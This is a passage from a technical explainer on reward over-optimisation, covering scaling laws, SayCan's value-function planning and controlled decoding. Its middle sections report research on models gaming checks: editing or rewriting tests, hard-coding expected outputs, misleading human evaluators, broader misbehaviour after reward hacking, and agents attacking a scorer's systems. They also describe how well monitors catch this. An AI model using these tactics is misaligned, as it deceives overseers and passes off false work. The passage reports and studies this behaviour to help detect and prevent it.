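best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b come from fitting the data and differ between the two formulas. The researchers chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The second formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

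The next table evaluates the reinforcement learning formula with a = 1 and b = 0.4, which are invented values that show the shape.

| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 36 | 6 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 144 | 12 | 0.07 |
| 196 | 14 | −0.78 |

The peak, at d = e^(a/b − 1), is fairly flat, so stopping early loses little of the gain. At a divergence of 9, less than half the divergence at the peak, the policy has 94% of the possible gain. Stopping much too late can leave the policy worse than it was before training.

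Larger proxies slowed the decline. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

One question from the best-of-n experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers sampled from the policy, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, and its gold score was 0.48. Of 100 answers, the highest-scoring was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The decline in gold score is clear only in averages, however. Of 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was about potholes, and its gold score was slightly higher than that of "A sponge".

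*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curve to methods without a reward model, such as DPO, using GPT-4's comparisons in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

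Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the largest gain a policy can achieve:

gain ≈ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(pM) ) )

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because training resembles picking the best of many random draws from a normal distribution, and the best of M draws grows only as √(2 log M). If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log(pM) from 8.0 to 12.6, which raises the largest possible gain by about 25%. The allowed divergence should grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller one wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

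Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated a model's score as the truth, so neither study covers errors in human judgment.

### Tests that a model can cheat

A program that checks results can be wrong too, especially if the model can alter it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that makes such cheating easy to measure. The model has to combine several numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. One file contains the problem and another contains the test, and the model can edit both. It earns a reward if the test passes. A separate check, not used in training, compares the expression with the original problem.

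When the researchers trained eight models with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning first, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at arithmetic. They then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying reinforcement learning. Around 190 of the solutions (1.2%) cheated, but they stayed in the data because the filter kept every solution that passed the test. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated on over 96% of problems, but Llama 3.1 8B almost never did.

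The demonstrations also seem to have taught a particular method of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test so that it would pass, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had discovered cheating without demonstrations changed the target to a number it could reach. Developers therefore have to check more than the scores of the examples they use for initial supervised training.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating in finished models. The researchers altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions and told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On tasks from SWE-bench, which involve real software with many files, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected value in the tests was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with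 one wrong value, it passed only 2.9% of the time.

Some models edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly. A model could also return an object that compares as equal to any value. These results come from 2025 models on tasks designed to encourage cheating, so they don't show how often a model cheats on ordinary work.

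### Judges that a model can mislead

Training on hearts and thumbs-up can lead a model to flatter or manipulate its users, but even careful evaluators paid to find mistakes can be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning.

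| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model for general chat | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the outputs more correct. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. The evaluators had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests.

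The reward for programs imitated the simple tests that people tend to write, and the strategies that exploited it also fooled human evaluators. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled evaluators far less often. The time limits probably made evaluators easier to fool, and the models were small. But a developer who relies on quick human ratings to check a model has a similar problem, because the ratings can rise without any improvement in the work.

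### Whether reward hacking spreads to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can also start to misbehave elsewhere. They told the model about possible cheats, either through further training on synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in Anthropic's own coding environments, where the cheats worked. The model's misbehaviour in six later tests on unrelated matters included sabotage, cooperating with malicious people and pretending to be aligned.

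Anthropic found three effective remedies: preventing the cheating, adding safety training that covered varied situations, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Inoculation prompting is meant to keep the model from learning to see itself as disobedient when it cheats, so that it is less likely to misbehave in other situations.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic's model and environments are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried it with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats but told the models not to use them. When about 70,000 synthetic documents replaced that description, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

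Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. After training with the documents, the average rate of misbehaviour across the tests was 12.8% and 10.0% in two runs with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, and 6.3% and 5.7% with the 32-billion-parameter one. Much of the misbehaviour came from one test about framing a colleague, on which one run with the smaller model misbehaved 65% of the time. The larger Olmo clearly misbehaved more than a control model trained in environments where the cheats didn't work. The result for the smaller one was less certain because its control had drifted towards misbehaviour too.

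The documents may account for some of the effect. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents increased misbehaviour in the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic saw no such increase. When they combined documents and prompts, the larger GPT-OSS learned to cheat but misbehaved less than before.

Inoculation prompting also gave unclear results. In six runs with different prompts, misbehaviour on two of the tests was highest with inoculation prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to inoculate models with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but reports that this didn't prevent wider misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it. Developers who use any of these remedies should therefore also test the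 model with prompts that resemble those used in training.

The evidence is firmer that models that learn one way to cheat also cheat in other ways. Khalifa and colleagues found that models trained on their arithmetic task also cheated on ordinary programming benchmarks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models used new ones more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked. Whether the effect extends to situations with no score to gain seems to depend on the model and how it learned to cheat.

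### Cheating by frontier models in 2026

Cheating has become common enough to make some capability measurements unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

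| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, since it may be able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for something other than the ability being tested, and excluding those attempts removes much of the data on long tasks. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the evaluation does not measure how much of the cheating came from training.

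In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a set of security tasks called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had helped one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

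The agents had already found a way to get the answers without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by obvious cheating, so they worked hard to make the answers look legitimate. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that drives its actions. But the case suggests that a rule against visible cheating can lead agents to target the scorer itself.

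### Signs to watch for

The clearest sign of exploitation is a reward that rises while an independent measure of the same work stays flat or falls. In Countdown-Code, the test passed more often as the number of correct expressions collapsed. A developer can look for this by scoring a sample of each batch with a second grader that doesn't affect training. For example, if 90% of programs pass the training tests but only 60% pass a hidden set, the developer should read the programs that pass only the training tests.

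A sudden jump in reward is also worth investigating. Several models in Countdown-Code began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. But a jump does not prove cheating, because legitimate learning can also be sudden, as it was in Sun and colleagues' factory puzzle.

Reading transcripts can show whether a model is exploiting the reward, if the developer reads enough of them. If 1.2% of solutions cheat, as in the data from o4-mini, a random sample of 50 has a 45% chance of including at least one cheat, and a sample of 250 has a 95% chance. It also helps to choose some transcripts deliberately, such as very short solutions, edits to test files and successes on problems that the model had always failed. Cursor's invalid tool calls show that failed and discarded attempts need to be read too.

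A language model can search more transcripts than a person can, but it misses some of the cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on larger software tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes planting known exploits in an environment so that a program can reliably detect whether a model uses them. The program detects only the planted exploits, so a model that rarely uses them may still use others.

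If a model earns reward by persuading evaluators, developers may not detect the problem by reading its outputs, because they can be fooled too. Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activations. Their method was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than chance on their own model.

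### Remedies and the evidence for them

**KL penalty and early stopping.** In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policy reached the same gold score at any given KL divergence with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping early. They warn that this may depend on the training settings, and Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings of InstructGPT were poor without a penalty. Early stopping requires an independent measure of quality, because the peak in quality isn't visible in the proxy score.

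A KL penalty is weak protection against a simple cheat. Suppose the reference model cheats in 1% of attempts, and a cheat always earns a reward of 1. A policy that always cheats, but keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among cheats, has a KL divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.6. With a β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.09, so cheating still earns 0.91, far more than honest work that succeeds half the time. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, models learned to cheat under most of the penalty strengths tested, including 0.02. In two comparisons, a stronger penalty also made the model's written reasoning less likely to mention the cheat, which would make transcripts less useful for detecting it.

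**Fresh labels.** Developers can update the reward model with new rankings during training, as InstructGPT's developers did. Gao and colleagues calculate that if k reward models each cover an equal share of the distance d, the gold score is b · d · log k higher than with a single reward model. With the values in the earlier table, one reward model gives a gold score of 1.35 at d = 8, while two in succession give 3.56. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The new rankings will still contain any mistake that the labellers keep making.

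An ensemble of reward models is harder to exploit because an output has to take advantage of errors in several models at once. If three reward models score an answer 2.0, 1.9 and −0.5, the average is 1.13, but a cautious developer can use the lowest score, −0.5. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a gold model like Gao and colleagues' and found that cautious ensembles eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. With PPO, they did so only when combined with a suitable KL penalty.

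The members of an ensemble need to make different mistakes. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation needed by giving all members the same underlying network and separate final layers. It also cites earlier work in which ensembles did better when each member was pretrained separately from scratch, which takes far more computation. If every member learns from rankings that favour long answers, even the lowest of their scores will favour long answers.

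When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks, though models could still write code tailored to the test cases they saw. During training, a developer can run the final tests on a separate copy that the model can't reach.

Letting models report a faulty task and end the attempt also reduced cheating. On contradictory software tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating on contradictory puzzles from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33% of them. These experiments changed the instructions and options given to models that had already been trained. In training, a reward for reporting faults would need its own checks, or a model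 could learn to report a fault whenever a task is hard, much as Cursor's agent learned to ask needless questions.

**Held-out graders.** For programs, the independent grader can be a larger set of tests, and for factual answers it can be experts with plenty of time. For this purpose, EleutherAI's collection includes a secure verifier alongside the exploitable ones. A held-out grader should also check the examples for supervised fine-tuning, because the 190 cheating solutions in Countdown-Code had all passed the test that the model was about to train on. If the developer uses the grader to choose between many checkpoints, it gradually loses its independence, because this also favors checkpoints that benefit from its errors. A final evaluation therefore needs problems and graders that were not used in those choices.

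## Using value functions at runtime: the SayCan procedure

SayCan never trains its language model on a reward, so the model cannot learn to exploit one. However, the robot carries out whichever option scores highest, so it can choose an option because its chance of success was overestimated. Ahn and colleagues built SayCan for a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen with 15 kinds of object and five known locations. The language model was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters.

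### The selection loop

SayCan starts with an instruction in plain language and a fixed list of skills. Each skill has a short description, a controller that moves the robot, and a way to estimate whether the skill would succeed from the current state.

1. Score the descriptions. The prompt puts the instruction as a question and opens the answer with "I would: 1." The language model then computes how probable each skill's description is as the next piece of text. Since it only scores descriptions from the list, it cannot propose a vacuum cleaner.

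2. Estimate success. For each skill, a value function or a simpler rule estimates the chance that the robot would complete it now.

3. Multiply the two numbers and run the skill with the highest product.

4. Add that skill's description to the prompt and return to the first step. The loop ends when "done" has the highest product.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot is not yet near a sponge.

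| Skill | Language score | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Based on the language model alone, the robot would try to pick up the sponge, which it cannot yet reach. The product is higher for finding a sponge first, so the robot does that. When it arrives, the chance of picking up the sponge may rise to 0.9, and the prompt now includes "find a sponge" as the first step. If the language score for picking it up is then 0.7, the product is 0.63 and the robot reaches for it. In the real kitchen, the system responded to a similar request by finding a sponge, picking it up, bringing it to the person and stopping.

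An operator can read both scores for every skill at every step, and so can usually tell whether a bad choice came from the language model or the estimate of success.

### What the product assumes

Ahn and colleagues justify the multiplication with a simple probability argument:

p(skill makes progress) ∝ p(skill succeeds | current state) · p(skill is the right next step | instruction)

The argument assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, and that a successful one makes progress with a probability equal to its language score. The first assumption is reasonable for a missed grasp, but it ignores any harm a failure causes, so the formula treats knocking over a glass the same as closing the gripper on air.

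The second assumption is weaker, because the probability a language model gives a piece of text also depends on its wording. Ahn and colleagues found that misspelled skill names, or "a" in place of "an", could distort the scores. If every example in the prompt was about apples, the scores for apples became unreliable too.

The language model scores skills using only the instruction and the steps so far, so all information about the current state has to come from the success estimates. If the model gives the right skill almost no probability, even a perfect success estimate won't get it chosen. The estimates also need a common scale across skills. If the estimates for one type of skill are twice as high as they should be, the robot will choose that type too often.

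### Where the success estimates came from

In principle, a learned value function supplies every affordance in SayCan. In the kitchen experiments, only the skill of picking things up used one.

| Skill | What moved the robot | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | A policy trained by imitation | A learned value function, rescaled |
| Go to a place or find an object | A route planner | A function of distance |
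| Put down an object | A scripted motion | Always 1 |
| Done | Nothing | Always 0.1 |

For picking up objects, the value function rates possible arm movements, and the system uses the highest rating it finds. These ratings could not be used directly as probabilities, so the researchers rescaled them, setting ratings of 0.2 or less to 0 and ratings of 0.5 or more to 1. A rating of 0.35, for example, became 0.5. They chose the two limits by experiment.

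The value function also belonged to a different policy from the one that moved the arm. Ahn and colleagues trained the value function by reinforcement learning, but they moved the arm with policies trained by imitation because those succeeded more often. A high value meant that the reinforcement learning policy would probably succeed from that position, which is useful but indirect evidence about the imitation policy.

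The robot did not search for objects, because the researchers assumed that it already had every object's location. The printed distance formula contains a slip, but it covers distances from 0 to 100 metres, so any spot in a kitchen would presumably score close to 1.

The fixed value of 0.1 for "done" lets the robot stop when nothing else is feasible and discourages it from stopping too soon. Suppose the robot has delivered the first of two sodas, and the language model gives "done" 0.6 and "find a pepsi" 0.2. If the second soda is easy to reach, the products are 0.06 and about 0.2, so the robot continues. Ahn and colleagues show a run in which the success estimates prevented an early stop this way.

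### Results in two kitchens

The researchers tested 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and in a real one. Three people judged whether each plan could fulfil the instruction and whether the robot actually fulfilled it. Each counted as a success if at least two of them said yes. The table shows results from the mock kitchen.

| Type of instruction | Number | Planned | Executed | Planned without value functions |
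|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single skill | 15 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Vague nouns, such as "a fruit" | 15 | 67% | 47% | 53% |
| Vague verbs, such as "restock" | 15 | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93% | 87% | 93% |
| Dependent on the current state | 11 | 64% | 55% | 18% |
| Requests from the public | 15 | 87% | 87% | 67% |
| Many steps | 15 | 73% | 47% | 67% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 74% | 67% |

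In the real kitchen, the system planned 81% of the instructions correctly and executed 60%. (The results by type imply slightly lower totals, 79% and 58%.) Planning accuracy barely fell with the move to the real kitchen, so most of the drop in execution came from the robot's physical skills.

Value functions helped most when the right plan depended on the current state, for example if the robot was asked to put a can on the far counter while already holding it. Without value functions, planning success on these tasks fell from 64% to 18%. The percentages are imprecise because this was a drop from seven successful instructions to two. When the instruction spelled out the steps, removing the value functions made no difference.

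Ahn and colleagues also let the language model write its plan freely and matched each step to the most similar skill. This was the better of the two methods without value functions, and it planned 74% of the instructions correctly, compared with 84% for SayCan. SayCan roughly halved the planning failure rate of the language scores alone, from 33% to 16%. The paper's introduction claims that grounding nearly doubles performance, but the planning success rate rose only from 67% to 84%.

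The language model caused 65% of the remaining errors and the affordances caused 35%, or about ten and six of the 16 failed plans. On long tasks, the model's most common error was stopping too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, such as a request for a snack that isn't an apple. Having the model write a short explanation before scoring the skills helped in the examples the researchers show, but they don't report a success rate.

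Because the language model is a separate part, a developer can replace it without retraining the robot. With FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model, the same system planned 70% of the instructions correctly and executed 61%. A better language model therefore improved the robot's performance, although the robot's skills limited how much its execution improved.

### Adding drawers

To add a skill, a developer supplies its controller, its description, an estimate of its chance of success and a few example plans for the prompt. Ahn and colleagues did this for opening, closing and using drawers. In 21 attempts at three instructions, the system always planned correctly but succeeded only 33% of the time. The robot often failed to open a drawer wide enough or to close it completely. Performance on other instructions did not fall.

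This is good evidence that the language model can use a new skill without further training. It is weaker evidence about value functions, because the drawer skills used a rule instead of a learned value function. The system treated every drawer skill as possible if the robot was next to the drawer.

### What "without additional training" leaves out

Ahn and colleagues describe SayCan as working "without additional training", which is true of the language model and the combined system, but the robot's skills took a great deal of training. People remotely controlled 10 robots over 11 months to produce 68,000 demonstrations for the imitation policies. The robots also made 276,000 attempts on their own, and 12,000 successful ones went into the training data. Human raters removed episodes in which the robot hit something, disturbed other objects or attempted something impossible.

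The team trained the value functions in a simulated version of the kitchen. Training began with demonstrations, so that the policy had some successes to learn from, and continued with the policy's own attempts. A second neural network made the simulated images look more realistic. Training ran for about 100 hours on 16 of Google's TPU chips, with 3,000 processes collecting attempts and another 3,000 computing the targets for the value function. Training the imitation policies took about 27 hours on 16 chips. Over the whole project, the team ran 366 evaluations of its models on real robots.

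SayCan's prompt contained 17 example plans. In a text-only simulation of the robot, the language model planned 10% of the test instructions correctly with no examples and 88% with all 17. To count as correct, a plan also had to end with "done". Most of the gain from the first few examples came from the model learning to end its plans.

The approach therefore avoids fine-tuning a 540-billion-parameter model, but the robot must still learn individual skills, such as picking up a can. Once the robot has these skills, the approach can combine them to follow instructions that nobody trained it on.

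### Feedback, text and long-term payoff

SayCan adds each skill to the prompt whether or not the robot completed it. If the robot drops the sponge, the language model plans the next step as though the robot were still holding it, and only the value functions can reveal the problem. *Inner Monologue* (2022) adds the missing information to the prompt. One model detects whether the last skill succeeded, another describes the objects in view, and a person can add comments. The language model can then plan a second attempt or choose another object. This feedback doesn't change the language model's weights, so it has an effect only while the text stays in the prompt.

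Another limitation is the fixed list of complete descriptions. *Grounded Decoding* (2023) uses models of the robot's situation to guide the language model while it generates text. (The next section covers guidance of single tokens.)

SayCan also chooses only one step at a time. Suppose a robot has to carry five cups to the kitchen. Picking up the nearest cup is relevant and feasible, but fetching a tray first might save four trips. Multiplying relevance by feasibility doesn't account for the saved trips. In *SayCanPay*, Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023) add a learned model that estimates the long-term payoff of each action, and a search that compares whole sequences of actions before the agent starts. They report better plans than those from other language-model planners. The payoff is closer to a value in the usual reinforcement-learning sense, since SayCan estimates only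 whether the next skill will succeed.

### Value functions in models that output movements

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements, usually in short sequences called action chunks. These robots don't choose from a list of skills, so a value function used at runtime has to score the model's candidate movements instead.

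The simplest method samples several movements and runs the one with the highest value. Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Your Generalists*, did this with a value function trained offline on recorded attempts. The same value function improved five different robot policies in tests covering 12 tasks in total. The method does not need access to a policy's weights, so it also works with a model that somebody else controls.

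Other methods use the value function earlier. *V-VLAPS* (2026) adds a value function to a planner that searches possible sequences of actions, so the search spends more time on promising branches. *Guided Action Flow* (2026) works with models that turn random numbers into a movement over several steps. At each step, it shifts the unfinished movement slightly in the direction that raises its estimated value. Both systems keep the robot model frozen.

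The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses a value function during training to improve the policy's weights. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes. Its value function is a separate, smaller network that predicts from camera images how many steps remain until the task is complete. The training method has three stages, which the developers can repeat.

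1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert sometimes takes control to correct a mistake.

2. The value function learns from all the attempts so far. Each step costs 1, and a failed attempt has a large extra cost.

3. The value function gives each recorded action an advantage, and the policy learns to reproduce all the actions, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input.

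Suppose the value function predicts 100 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30. The robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +20. If the second prediction is 70 instead, the advantage is −20. At runtime, the robot's input always includes "Advantage: positive". This is return-conditioned training with a single bit in place of a target return, and the value function isn't used at runtime.

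Training on the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour for espresso and the harder kind of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each raised hourly output by 50% without human corrections. Each round of box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. Hourly output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

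The method could also correct a specific fault. The robot had often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, but after two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. A policy trained with PPO on the same data as the main T-shirt policy had much lower hourly output. Amin and colleagues think the shared data slightly favoured PPO, because their own method had helped collect it. But they had to make PPO's updates very small to keep training stable on data that the current policy had not produced.

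These are the company's own measurements, and people still had to label outcomes, reset the scene and intervene. But the tasks were far longer and more varied than picking up a can, and the robot once made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. The model also partly keeps SayCan's separation between choosing a subtask and carrying it out, although one network now does both. It outputs its next subtask in words, such as picking up the coffee cup, before it generates the movements.

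### One value model used both ways

*RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same value model for training and for runtime steering. The model has 8 billion parameters and estimates how many seconds remain until a robot completes an instruction. The researchers took its training targets from the timestamps of over 7,000 hours of recordings, so nobody had to rate the robot's progress.

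For reinforcement learning, they rewarded reductions in the estimated time remaining. Each step before success has a reward of −1, plus 0.1 for every second the estimate falls or minus 0.1 for every second it rises. Ignoring discounting, a step that cuts the estimate from 12 seconds to 9 has a reward of −1 + 0.3 = −0.7. A step that raises it from 12 seconds to 20, perhaps because the robot dropped something, has a reward of −1 − 0.8 = −1.8.

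The offline training experiments used a two-armed robot on four tasks. The training data included about 100 successful recordings per task and the failures that occurred while collecting them. Each policy had 20 attempts at each task.

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for success only | 22.5% |
| The same, plus Robometer, an earlier value model | 63.8% |
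| The same, plus RynnValue | 82.5% |

For runtime steering, Huang and colleagues froze a different robot model, which can also generate images of the results of its actions. At each decision, the model proposed four action chunks, and RynnValue selected the one whose generated images showed the most progress. This raised average success on two tasks from 67.5% to 80.0%. Using Robometer instead of RynnValue raised it only to 72.5%, so the quality of the value model seems to matter as well as the number of candidates. A version of the robot model trained with reinforcement learning was within 5 points of the steered model on both tasks.

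With only 20 attempts per task, a gap of 5 points is a single attempt. The gain from steering is five extra successes in 40, which could easily be chance. Steering was also tested on two tasks that the frozen model could already do fairly often. On the other two tasks, the model used for offline training never succeeded after supervised fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning with RynnValue reached 90% and 50%. Choosing among four proposals is unlikely to match that if none of them is good.

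Errors in a value model can also do harm during training. When Huang and colleagues used RynnValue to remove poor segments from a set of demonstrations, the average success rate rose from 35.0% to 42.5%, but success at putting a box in a drawer fell from 40% to zero. The value model received only images from cameras around the workspace, which may not have shown whether the grip was secure, so it probably discarded useful segments.

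### Which use prevails in robotics

The most common way to adapt a robot model still needs no value function. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on the target robot as the default, and says reinforcement learning from deployment has only recently become practical at scale, with Physical Intelligence's method as its example. *ExToken* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning with GRPO does not need a value function either.

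Using value functions in training appears to be more established than using them at runtime. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes several methods that train robot models offline with value functions, including two that penalise overestimates for actions outside the recordings. Amin and colleagues, who report the strongest results on long physical tasks, also used value functions in training. They did not compare their method with runtime steering, however, so their results don't show that steering would have done worse. Huang and colleagues compared the two directly on two short tasks, and training did only slightly better.

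The boundary is also less sharp than it was in 2022. The 2025 survey describes RL Token, which freezes the large robot model and trains a small policy and value function on top of it. In their online experiments, Huang and colleagues similarly kept a large model's weights fixed and used feedback to train a small policy, which chose the random numbers from which the large model generated the robot's movements. The robots succeeded 72.5% of the time when RynnValue supplied part of the reward, compared with 48.8% when the reward depended only on success.

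## Choosing between training the weights and steering at runtime

RynnValue could improve a robot either by training the model's weights or by choosing among a frozen model's proposed movements. If training includes a KL penalty, its target is a policy that a frozen model and an accurate value function can also produce together at runtime. In practice, the two approaches differ in how closely they approximate that policy and in when they use compute.

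### One best policy, two ways to produce it

Suppose a model has to choose among several options. The reference model gives option a the probability p(a), and the expected reward for choosing it is v(a). With a KL penalty of strength β, the developer wants the probabilities π(a) that maximise

J = Σ π(a) · v(a) − β · Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / p(a) )

The first sum is the expected reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. To find the maximum, take the formula from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO,

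π*(a) = p(a) · exp( v(a) / β ) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for v(a) gives v(a) = β · log( π*(a) / p(a) ) + β · log Z. Substituting this into J cancels p(a) and leaves

J = β · log Z − β · Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π*(a) )

Only the second term depends on π. Its sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference model's probabilities multiplied by exp(value/β) and renormalised.

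Training with PPO or DPO moves the weights towards π*, so the model eventually produces these probabilities by itself. Runtime steering leaves the weights unchanged and does the multiplication every time the system makes a choice.

To apply the formula to the three skills from the spilled-drink example, let the value of each skill be the logarithm of its estimated chance of success.

| Skill | Language score | Chance of success | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
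|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Go to the table | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With β = 1, exp(log 0.9) is 0.9, so the formula multiplies the language score by the chance of success. The result is SayCan's product, divided by 0.38 so that the three numbers add up to 1. With β = 0.5, the formula squares the chance of success, which almost rules out the sponge the robot can't reach.

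This is the best compromise because it gives the highest value of the objective J. With β = 1, J is −1.85 if the robot follows the language scores alone, −1.31 if it always looks for a sponge, and −0.97 under the best policy.

This identity follows from the derivation above and applies to a single choice of skill. Ahn and colleagues justified the product differently, by considering the probability that a skill makes progress, and their robot takes the skill with the highest product instead of sampling. The identity also requires the value to be the logarithm of the chance of success. If the value were the chance itself, the best policy at β = 1 would be 0.40, 0.46 and 0.14, and the robot would still reach for the distant sponge 40% of the time.

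### Guiding a text one token at a time

A language model makes hundreds of choices in one answer, so a system that steers it needs a value for unfinished text. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines this value as the average reward the finished answer would get if the frozen model wrote the rest. The system then repeats four steps to write each token.

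1. The frozen model gives a probability for each possible next token.

2. A value model scores the text as it would read with each candidate token added.

3. The system multiplies each probability by exp(value/β) and renormalises.

4. It samples a token and adds it to the text.

(In this literature, the setting called λ or β often multiplies the value, so it corresponds to 1/β here.)

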